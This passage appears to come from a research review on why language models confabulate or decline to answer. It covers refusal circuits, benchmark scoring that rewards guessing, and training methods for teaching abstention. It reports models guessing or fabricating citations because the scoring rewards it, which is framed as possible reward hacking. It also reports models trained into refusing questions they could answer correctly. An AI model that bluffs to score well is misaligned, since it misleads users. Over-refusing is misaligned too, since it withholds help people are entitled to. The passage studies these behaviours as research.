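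Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Some components of the model retrieve facts about a name by drawing information from the point in the text where the name appears. Adding the "unknown" direction made these components draw less information from that point, even for known names.

Ferrando and colleagues had found the directions in the pretrained version of Gemma, yet the same directions controlled refusals in the chat version. Fine-tuning seems to have used an ability to recognize names that the model had already gained in pretraining. But it didn't make it easy for the model to report whether it recognized a name. When the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film, and told it to answer yes or no, it leaned towards yes even for unknown names.

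#### A refusal that recognition switches off

Experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest how recognising a person or topic affects whether the model declines to answer. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a record of him. The researchers traced which internal features contributed to the first word of the apology and found a group of "can't answer" features that seems to be active by default whenever a user asks a question in a chat. Haiku answers ordinary questions because other features, which respond to familiar people and topics, suppress that group. Michael Jordan's name activates these other features, unlike Michael Batkin's.

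When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named sports apparently at random, including chess. The default of declining to answer also seems to belong to the chat assistant rather than to how the model continues text in general. When given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to complete outside the chat format, Haiku wrote "Pickleball".

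The system fails when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model doesn't know the fact. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active on Karpathy's name, and strongly suppressing them brought back the refusal. The wrong answer was plausible because, with the refusal switched off, the model completed the sentence with a well-known title from Karpathy's field.

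This explanation is persuasive for a few prompts. But altering a reply required changes much larger than the features' normal activity, and in one experiment, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. The traced features are therefore only part of what determines whether Haiku answers.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Karpathy's case is one example of a gap that *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured in four Polish models called Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models "Who is X? Answer in one sentence." about 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 with invented names.

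In all four models, a simple classifier applied to the hidden state just before the reply distinguished famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.99. It did equally well on famous and obscure athletes, so it was not just detecting odd-looking names. It also worked equally well in the smallest and largest models.

The answers were far less reliable. The smallest model got none of the 42 famous athletes right in all five attempts, and the largest got 19. The strict grader counted some answers as wrong only because a length limit had cut them off, but a more lenient grader still raised the counts to only 6 for the smallest model and 33 for the largest. Many wrong answers identified the athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

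Brzezinka then tried to predict which answers about the famous athletes alone would be wrong. The best classifier reached 0.93 in the largest model, but that figure is based on nine athletes with errors, and in some other cases a classifier did no better than chance. A familiarity check can therefore flag an invented "Roman Lewandowicz", but it is not a reliable way to flag a false claim about the real Lewandowski.

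Learners probably encounter the second kind of error more often, because courses mostly deal with well-known people, places and theories. The same kind of error would also explain why GPT-4.1's references so often named a real paper but got its details wrong.

### The push to answer and the late correction

Names are only one reason for a model to abstain. A question may ask about the future, or about something that the supplied text doesn't mention. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied such questions in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They drew on three sets of questions:

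- KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer, such as those about unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that look reasonable but have no answer in the accompanying passage.
- MuSiQue requires several steps of reasoning, and in the unanswerable versions one of the necessary documents is missing.

Each set also contains questions that do have answers.

Nguyen and colleagues looked at a single moment, just before the model writes its first token. At this point the model has given every possible token a score, or *logit*, which the software turns into a probability. They listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and counted all the others as the start of an answer. Their *commit-abstain margin* is a simple difference:

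Δ(x) = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

The model is set to answer question x if the margin Δ(x) is zero or more, and to abstain if it is negative. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, meaning that the logit of its most probable answering token was 3.25 higher than that of its most probable abstaining token. This made the answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model started to answer and then changed course.

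The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.811. Since the model computes the margin from its hidden state, the hidden state must contain information about which questions are unanswerable. Even so, the margin favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

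#### Finding the parts responsible

A language model has hundreds of components. *Attention heads* carry information from one token to another, and *MLP* blocks process the information at each token. To find out which components matter for the decision, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a dial that could turn its output down as far as zero. They left the model unchanged and trained only the dials, to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two ways, once with steady pressure to turn every dial up and once with steady pressure to turn every dial down.

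Most dials moved with the pressure. Nguyen and colleagues call a component *commitment-promoting* if its dial stayed up despite the downward pressure, and *abstention-promoting* if its dial stayed down despite the upward pressure. Together, these components make up the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%).

The two groups tend to sit at different depths. Two-thirds of the way through the layers, the commitment-promoting components outnumbered the others by more than two to one, and the numbers evened out only near the end. Similarly, the margin rose for the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions that the model went on to decline. It then fell sharply on those questions, but on the ones the model wrongly answered, it kept rising and fell later, by too little to make the model decline. On this account, a model answers an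 unanswerable question because the correction comes late and is too small.

Experiments that strengthened the components support part of this. When the abstention-promoting components were amplified up to threefold, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Even amplifying these components a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering some unanswerable questions, whereas amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated refusals of answerable ones.

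When the commitment-promoting components were switched off, far more decisions flipped from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way (3.4%), the opposite of what was expected. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions much less well. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components also maintain the distinction between the two kinds of question. The dials sort components by how their effect *differs* between the two kinds, not by whether they push towards an answer overall. The picture of an accelerator and a weak brake is therefore too simple, although the evidence for a late correction doesn't depend on it.

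#### What a small classifier can recover

If the components carry more information than the final margin uses, another program should be able to use it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on the contributions of 16 to 64 components in each model and used it to decide whether to answer. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points better than the models' own margins. On two sets of questions it had not seen in training, it beat the margins by an average of 6.9 points.

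The classifier reduced unnecessary refusals more than it reduced confabulation. Wrong refusals fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of the answerable questions. If the tests contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the figures suggest, an accuracy of 81.4% means that the model still answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones, down from about 30%.

Most of the gain does not depend on locating the circuit. HaMI, an earlier classifier that reads the hidden state without doing so, averaged about 79% on the same tests, compared with 55% for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy probably scored lower partly because a model that correctly declines to answer every time is as consistent as one that gives the right answer every time, so both have equally low entropy.

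The study covers only questions with no available answer. It leaves out wrong answers to questions that have one, including questions about birthdays missing from the model's training data and most of what students ask. The models are also much smaller than the leading chatbots, and a decision measured before the first word is weak evidence about models that reason at length before replying.

### Why some models act on the sign and others don't

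The experiments on Haiku and the Commit-Abstain Circuit seem to disagree. Haiku declines by default until something familiar suppresses the refusal, while in the ten smaller models the push to answer builds up first. The questions may partly explain the difference. The name "Michael Batkin" contains nothing familiar, but a question about a passage with a missing fact contains many recognisable names and relevant text, the kind of input that suppresses refusal in Haiku. The models' training also differs, and there is direct evidence that this matters.

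Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 answers from the four Bielik models, though two-thirds of the answers concerned athletes who were obscure or did not exist. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged the Bielik models from declining or hedging, but Google's Gemma-4-12B received the same prompts and often declined. It did so all five times it was asked about 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones. It also over-abstained, declining all five times for 7 of the famous athletes.

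Gemma's hidden states distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names less clearly than Bielik's did. Brzezinka therefore attributes Bielik's near-total failure to abstain to how its developers tuned it, not to its size or to missing information. The comparison covers only two model families and one type of question, but it is consistent with the argument that models learn to guess when post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

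## Why does guessing pay on the tests used to rank models?

Most of the tests that rank language models give one mark for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. On such a test, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will on average outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why confabulation persists even though developers have many ways to reduce it. The scoring advantage of guessing is hard to dispute, but it is much less certain how much confabulation the tests cause.

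### Why abstaining never wins

*Binary grading* gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a question has a limited number of plausible answers, and the grader will accept at least one of them. Even if the model has no idea which one, the probabilities it assigns to each answer being correct must add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero. A guess's expected score (the average over many such questions) equals its probability of being correct, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Some guess therefore always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right.

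Guessing can raise a score only slightly. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right, but one that guesses on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options will get about 250 right. A model with web search still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

### What an error penalty changes

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L marks, while abstaining still scores 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

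p − L × (1 − p)

This is above zero when:

p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the *correctness threshold*, t. A model that wants the highest score should answer when its chance of being right is above t, and abstain when it is below. Take a question on which the model is 60% confident, and assume that its confidence is accurate:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
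|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | 0 | Abstain |

A penalty of 9 points raises the threshold to 90%. Some prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) set a penalty of 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, then answering with 60% confidence earns 0.6 on average, less than the 0.75 for abstaining. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives 1 for a correct answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which are the scores under a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues mostly use the reward version because they find it easier to understand.

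C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind for recognition systems in 1970, and school examiners have long used *negative marking*. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which applies scoring schemes from education to language models, describes a common form that deducts 1/(n − 1) marks for a wrong answer to a question with n options. With four options, the penalty is a third of a mark, so the threshold for answering is 25%. Blind guessing then gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out even one option should still guess.

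The formula also assumes that the test-taker knows p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that its own version of the scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

### How ten influential benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. HELM Capabilities uses five and the Open LLM Leaderboard six, with three in common. The other two leaderboards, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), each rank models on a benchmark of their own. That makes ten benchmarks in all:

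| Benchmark | What it tests | What earns marks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Choosing the right option | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | Choosing the right option | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Choosing the right option | None |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Matching the reference answer | None |
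| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Matching the reference answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Obeying each instruction | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | Code that passes the tests | None |
| HLE | 2,500 expert-level questions | The correct answer | None |
| WildBench | Conversations with real users | A high rating from a language model | Some |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its instructions, the grading model should give 3 or 4 out of 10 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" rarely helps solve a problem, so it could get a 3 or 4 while a partly invented answer gets a 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the wording of the instructions and do not report testing it with real replies.

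Graders can also reward bluffing by mistake. Several of these benchmarks use a language model to check answers against the reference, and such graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

The ten benchmarks come from popular leaderboards and are not a random sample. BBQ, a test of social bias on HELM's safety leaderboard, is an exception to the pattern. In one of its questions, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene of a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, so the proof above does not apply. But the ten include tests that OpenAI and Google report when they release models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four other well-known benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, also give no credit for abstaining.

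### Two models on SimpleQA

Many SimpleQA questions are obscure, such as one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The grader counts abstentions separately from errors, so researchers can apply different scoring rules to the same replies. Developers often use accuracy as the main score, although it was not intended to be.

Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini:

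| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Unanswered | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points on accuracy, but its error rate is 56 points higher, so it gives about 12 extra wrong answers for every extra right one. If each error loses one mark, GPT-5-mini leads by more than 50 points. Any penalty above about 0.08 of a mark puts GPT-5-mini ahead, so you don't have to think errors are especially harmful to prefer it.

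With a penalty of 1, both scores are negative, so a program that always abstained would beat both models. GPT-5-mini was right on only 43% of the questions it answered, below the 50% threshold. Nobody had told it about a penalty, though, so this doesn't show that it ignored one.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess. GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered and got 21.8% right, slightly ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge. GPT-5-mini also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only about 6 points, so about one in ten of the extra guesses was right.

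### Stating the rules in the question

The right size for an error penalty depends on what the answer is for. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give the example of a wrong birthday, which is usually harmless, but not if a hospital needs the date to confirm that a patient is getting the right treatment. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. If the model isn't told the penalty, the test favours the model whose caution happens to match it.

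Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, questions that include the scoring rules for correct answers, errors and abstentions. For a threshold of 75%, the question would include an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below 75%, and a statement that abstaining will count as 75% correct. If there is no penalty for errors, the instruction is never to abstain. A good model could then guess in one setting and abstain in the other, much as students do when they know how an exam is marked.

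To see whether this would encourage developers to reduce confabulation, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check on SimpleQA with four leading models of early 2026. The model answers a question twice, independently. It then sees both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the software returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it:

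| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

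(The guide to the study's code, *Reproducing the experiments*, lists GPT-5.2 where the paper names GPT-5.)

When the rule was not stated, the researchers scored the same answers from each model at every penalty, so the difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. The check cut this share by about two-thirds, from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. But it also threw out some correct answers, so every model's accuracy fell. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the check.

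With the rule stated, the check improved every score, including accuracy. But Kalai and colleagues used a different check when there was no penalty. If the two answers disagreed, the model picked the better one instead of abstaining, so it could not lose marks by abstaining. This makes the improvement in accuracy less impressive. The second column shows that a penalty made the original check worthwhile even when the rule was not stated. The main advantage of stating the rule is that one model can adapt to several penalties. The models adapted somewhat even without the check. With a penalty of 1, telling GPT-5 the rule raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

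Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the confidence threshold rose, in all cases but one. However, the models did not abstain nearly enough when the penalty for errors was higher. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, although the model's instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to strong overconfidence.

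### Do models follow the stated threshold?

A model can also score badly because it doesn't apply the rule at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on four families of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), each at three stages of post-training. The questions were short and factual, and the instructions came from Kalai and colleagues.

At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. This increase isn't strong evidence that open rubrics work, because raising the threshold from 50% to 90% *lowered* abstention, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

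Unless the instruction itself changes how confident a model is, a model that follows the rule cannot answer more questions at a higher threshold, or answer a question there that it declined at a lower one. On average, the models made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of the questions, and the worst model did so on 40%. Some of these reversals may be noise, but the models were evidently reacting more to the wording of the instruction than to the threshold.

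The models' poor knowledge of their chances of being right does not fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, but changing the threshold still had little effect on how often they abstained when given questions to answer.

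Moon also tried having a separate program decide whether to answer. The program used questions with known answers to convert P(True), the model's estimate that its answer is right, into a probability. It then released the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. As intended, the program answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to only 4% at 90%. At 50% it also scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon set up the conversion on one collection of questions and used it on another that was harder for the models, the program answered too often at 75% and scored worse than abstaining every time.

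These results are for small models, and the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold. But even a large model may respond oddly. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. So if a model abstains more often after someone adds an open rubric, that is weak evidence that it is adjusting to the penalty for errors.

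### Problems with three categories and a stated penalty

Users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary questions without a stated scoring rule are more realistic. They argue that current tests keep models permanently "in exam mode", whereas stating the rule would let a model learn that exams are a special case. This is a reasonable hope, but their experiment doesn't test it. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and still guess when a student asks an ordinary question.

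*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering, and deducts 4 marks for each error without disclosing the penalty in the test. This measures how cautious the products are by default, but it sets a single confidence threshold, 80%, for everybody.

Grading is also difficult because many replies are neither a plain answer nor a plain "I don't know". "I would guess 1998" is a useful reply from a model that is 60% sure, but a grader with three categories has to treat it as an answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues say they chose the three categories for simplicity and would like tests to cover hedged language too. The choice of grader can greatly change how many replies count as abstentions. For one model, Moon found that a language model judging the whole reply counted 20% as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first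 sentence counted 1%.

One alternative from education is *confidence-based marking*, which *Check The Scoreboard* includes among its schemes. The test-taker answers and states a confidence level:

| Stated confidence | If correct | If wrong | Best choice when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | Above 80% |

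The ranges in the last column come from comparing expected scores. This scheme rewards an honest hedge but still gives no reason to abstain, because a low-confidence guess carries no penalty.

HLE reports a *calibration error*, which compares the confidence a model states with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this error does not measure hallucination. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, would be perfectly calibrated. If all those answers were right instead, the model would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible calibration. The first example is somewhat harsh, since a user who sees "0% confident" has been clearly warned. But some users ignore warnings, and for them an abstention would be safer.

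Penalties may also change rankings less than the SimpleQA comparison suggests. *Check The Scoreboard* compared 31 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The ranking under negative marking stayed close to the ranking by accuracy, partly because the penalty was mild and the models rarely abstained on the two easier sets. The reversal between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini depends on a very large difference in how often they abstain.

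### Tests that now deduct marks

Some newer tests penalise errors. Horokh and Rizzo report that in 2026 Anthropic used a *net score* that gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, also deducts marks for wrong answers. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, subtracts points for fabrications and can give a question a total below zero.

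These are new benchmarks or a company's own measure. Kalai and colleagues ask for a harder change: adding open rubrics to the established benchmarks. OpenAI argues that a good hallucination test has little effect while hundreds of accuracy-based tests still reward guessing.

### Does the incentive cause confabulation?

Evidence that guessing earns marks does not establish that the marks cause models to guess. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed effect is indirect, in that developers' efforts to raise benchmark scores make models guess more. Kalai and colleagues give good reasons to expect this, but they do not measure how much confabulation would disappear if the benchmarks changed. Vempala described the original research as "entirely theoretical", and the later experiment compares scoring rules on finished models, not models that developers trained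 or selected under different rules.

The incentive to guess evidently doesn't determine on its own how often models hallucinate. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so a developer can accept a lower score in return for fewer errors. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early models, even though most leading benchmarks kept binary grading.

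Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but do not separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to do so by testing twelve versions of open models, some taken right after pretraining and others at later stages, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions called for well-known sources, others called for real but obscure ones, and the rest had no correct source.

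Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models, but not in the original pretrained ones. Both results would be expected if post-training had taught models that answers with sources earn more reward. But before collecting any data, Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on the questions where it was most tempting, and this did not happen. A simpler explanation also fits the results. Post-trained models may just be better at doing what users ask, so they produce citations when asked.

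Naboulsi's verdict on whether the reward is to blame is "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes too. Researchers have begun to use the penalty arithmetic as a training reward, which makes a more direct test possible.

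## Can further training teach a model to say "I don't know"?

Further training can teach a model to say "I don't know", but it usually makes the model decline some questions it would have answered correctly. In the worst case, the model stops answering altogether. The most detailed evidence comes from small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so it shows which training methods can work but not how often leading chatbots decline to answer.

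### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The October 2025 version ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). The model should express doubt whenever that doubt would or should affect what the user does. It should normally use phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only on request.

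One of OpenAI's examples is the MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a text. Many programming tutorials print the hash of "hello", so the model may give it from memory. For "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. Giving the wrong hash breaks the rule even if the model first writes "I believe it's…". But a model may not abstain just to save effort. It also breaks the rule if it replies to a hard maths problem with "This question is too hard for me" without first trying to solve it.

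Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know something, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic adds that an unhelpful reply is never automatically the safe choice. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses.

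### How post-training discourages abstention

Post-training can work against these goals, first through the example answers developers supply. Some of these answers contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. Because the model can't recall those facts, the examples mainly teach it to give specific answers it has no basis for. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models were slow to learn new facts from examples and hallucinated more as they learned them.

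Training on example answers can also stop a model from abstaining. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the correct answers to questions from NaturalQuestions, a large set of factual questions. Before this training, the model abstained on 32.5% of the test questions when told that it could. Afterwards it never abstained. The share of questions it answered correctly rose from 23.0% to 30.1%, but the share it answered wrongly rose from 44.5% to 69.9%.

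Human preferences may have a similar effect. Developers often train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. If people prefer confident wording and don't check the facts, the reward model will give higher scores to confident wording too. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that this kind of training makes replies sound confident but less accurate, though it mentions this as background and does not measure it. Human preferences could explain the loss of calibration in post-training, but the cause may be something else.

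The evidence is stronger for right-or-wrong rewards, which developers use to train models in mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, the same binary grading that benchmarks use. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models this way on about 40,000 competition problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as maths problems with a necessary number missing. All four models declined these questions less often than before training. On one set of questions, the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined fell from 30% to 8%.

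Gao and colleagues found the same on factual questions, where right-or-wrong rewards soon reduced abstention to zero. But the effect on errors depended on the model. Qwen's wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because its right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore make a model more accurate, but they also train it to guess whenever it doesn't know.

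### Teaching refusals by example

The most direct remedy is to include "I don't know" among the example answers. R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts by identifying the questions the model can't answer. In Pan and colleagues' version, the model answers each training question 256 times. If none of the answers is right, "I don't know" replaces the correct answer in the training data. The developer then trains the model on the edited data as usual.

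R-Tuning reduces wrong answers, but it can also greatly reduce right ones. In Gao and colleagues' tests on NaturalQuestions, it cut Llama's wrong answers from 55.3% to 18.4% and its right answers from 38.7% to 24.8%. The drop in right answers was much larger on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions not used in the training. Llama got 81.7% of these right before R-Tuning and 10.3% after, when it declined 87.8%, evidently because it had learned to write "I don't know" without learning when to do so.

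### Rewarding abstention

With reinforcement learning, a developer can reward abstention without deciding in advance which questions the model should decline. A common *three-way reward* gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model then maximizes its expected reward by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

Most of these experiments use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several replies to the same question, and the software compares the reward for each reply with the rewards for the whole group:

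advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight replies, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. The three-way rewards add up to −4, so the mean is −0.5. The right answer is 1.5 above the mean, each abstention is 0.5 above it, and each wrong answer is 0.5 below it. The standard deviation is √0.5, or about 0.71, and dividing by it gives an advantage of +2.12 for the right answer, +0.71 for each abstention and −0.71 for each wrong answer. Training therefore reinforces the right answer most but also reinforces abstaining.

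With right-or-wrong rewards, the right answer among the same eight replies would have an advantage of +2.65, and each wrong answer or abstention would have an advantage of −0.38. The model would learn to abstain less on this question, even though five of its six attempts to answer were wrong.

### How a model stops trying

Now suppose that six of the eight replies are wrong answers and two are abstentions. Under the three-way reward, each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so the model learns to abstain. That is sensible for this question, but the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so it may also become less likely to answer others.

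Gao and colleagues found that in most groups containing both abstentions and attempted answers, every attempt was wrong. Early in training, these groups push the model towards abstaining before it has had much chance to improve its answers. If it starts answering "I don't know" in all eight replies, they all earn 0, so every advantage is also zero and the model stops learning. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". With the smallest of the three batch sizes they tried, the model soon abstained on every question.

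Developers usually add a safeguard against such large changes, a *KL anchor*, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this safeguard can fail. If p is the probability that the model answers a question, and v is the same quantity expressed as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then in the simplest case:

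rate of change of v = p(1 − p) × [g − β(v − v₀)]

Here g is the average number of marks the model gains by answering, v₀ is the value of v before training, and β is the strength of the anchor. When g is negative, it pushes v down, while the anchor pulls v back towards v₀. But both effects are multiplied by p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. The anchor's pull therefore fades as the model stops answering.

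If each question had its own v, the model would still end up answering roughly the right questions. Che and colleagues' proof of collapse requires that the questions share parameters and that answering every training question would earn a negative average reward. Under these conditions, the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

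Che and colleagues found that training on hard questions caused Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse easy ones. The model had to begin every reply by choosing either to answer or to refuse. On 500 questions that it could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the rewards for only the hard training questions, and the median stayed at 1.000.

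A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps. The model started answering again only after more than 6,000 steps, much longer than most developers would wait. Che and colleagues chose the training questions so that answering all of them would lose marks. The experiments therefore show that collapse can happen, but not how common it is.

GRPO can also make the size of the developer's error penalty irrelevant. Suppose seven of the eight replies are abstentions and the eighth is an answer. The answer's advantage is +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 mark or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Once answers are rare, a penalty of 9 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering drops from 90% to 50%.

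### Adjusting the reward to what the model knows

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one reply in the group is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If no reply is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

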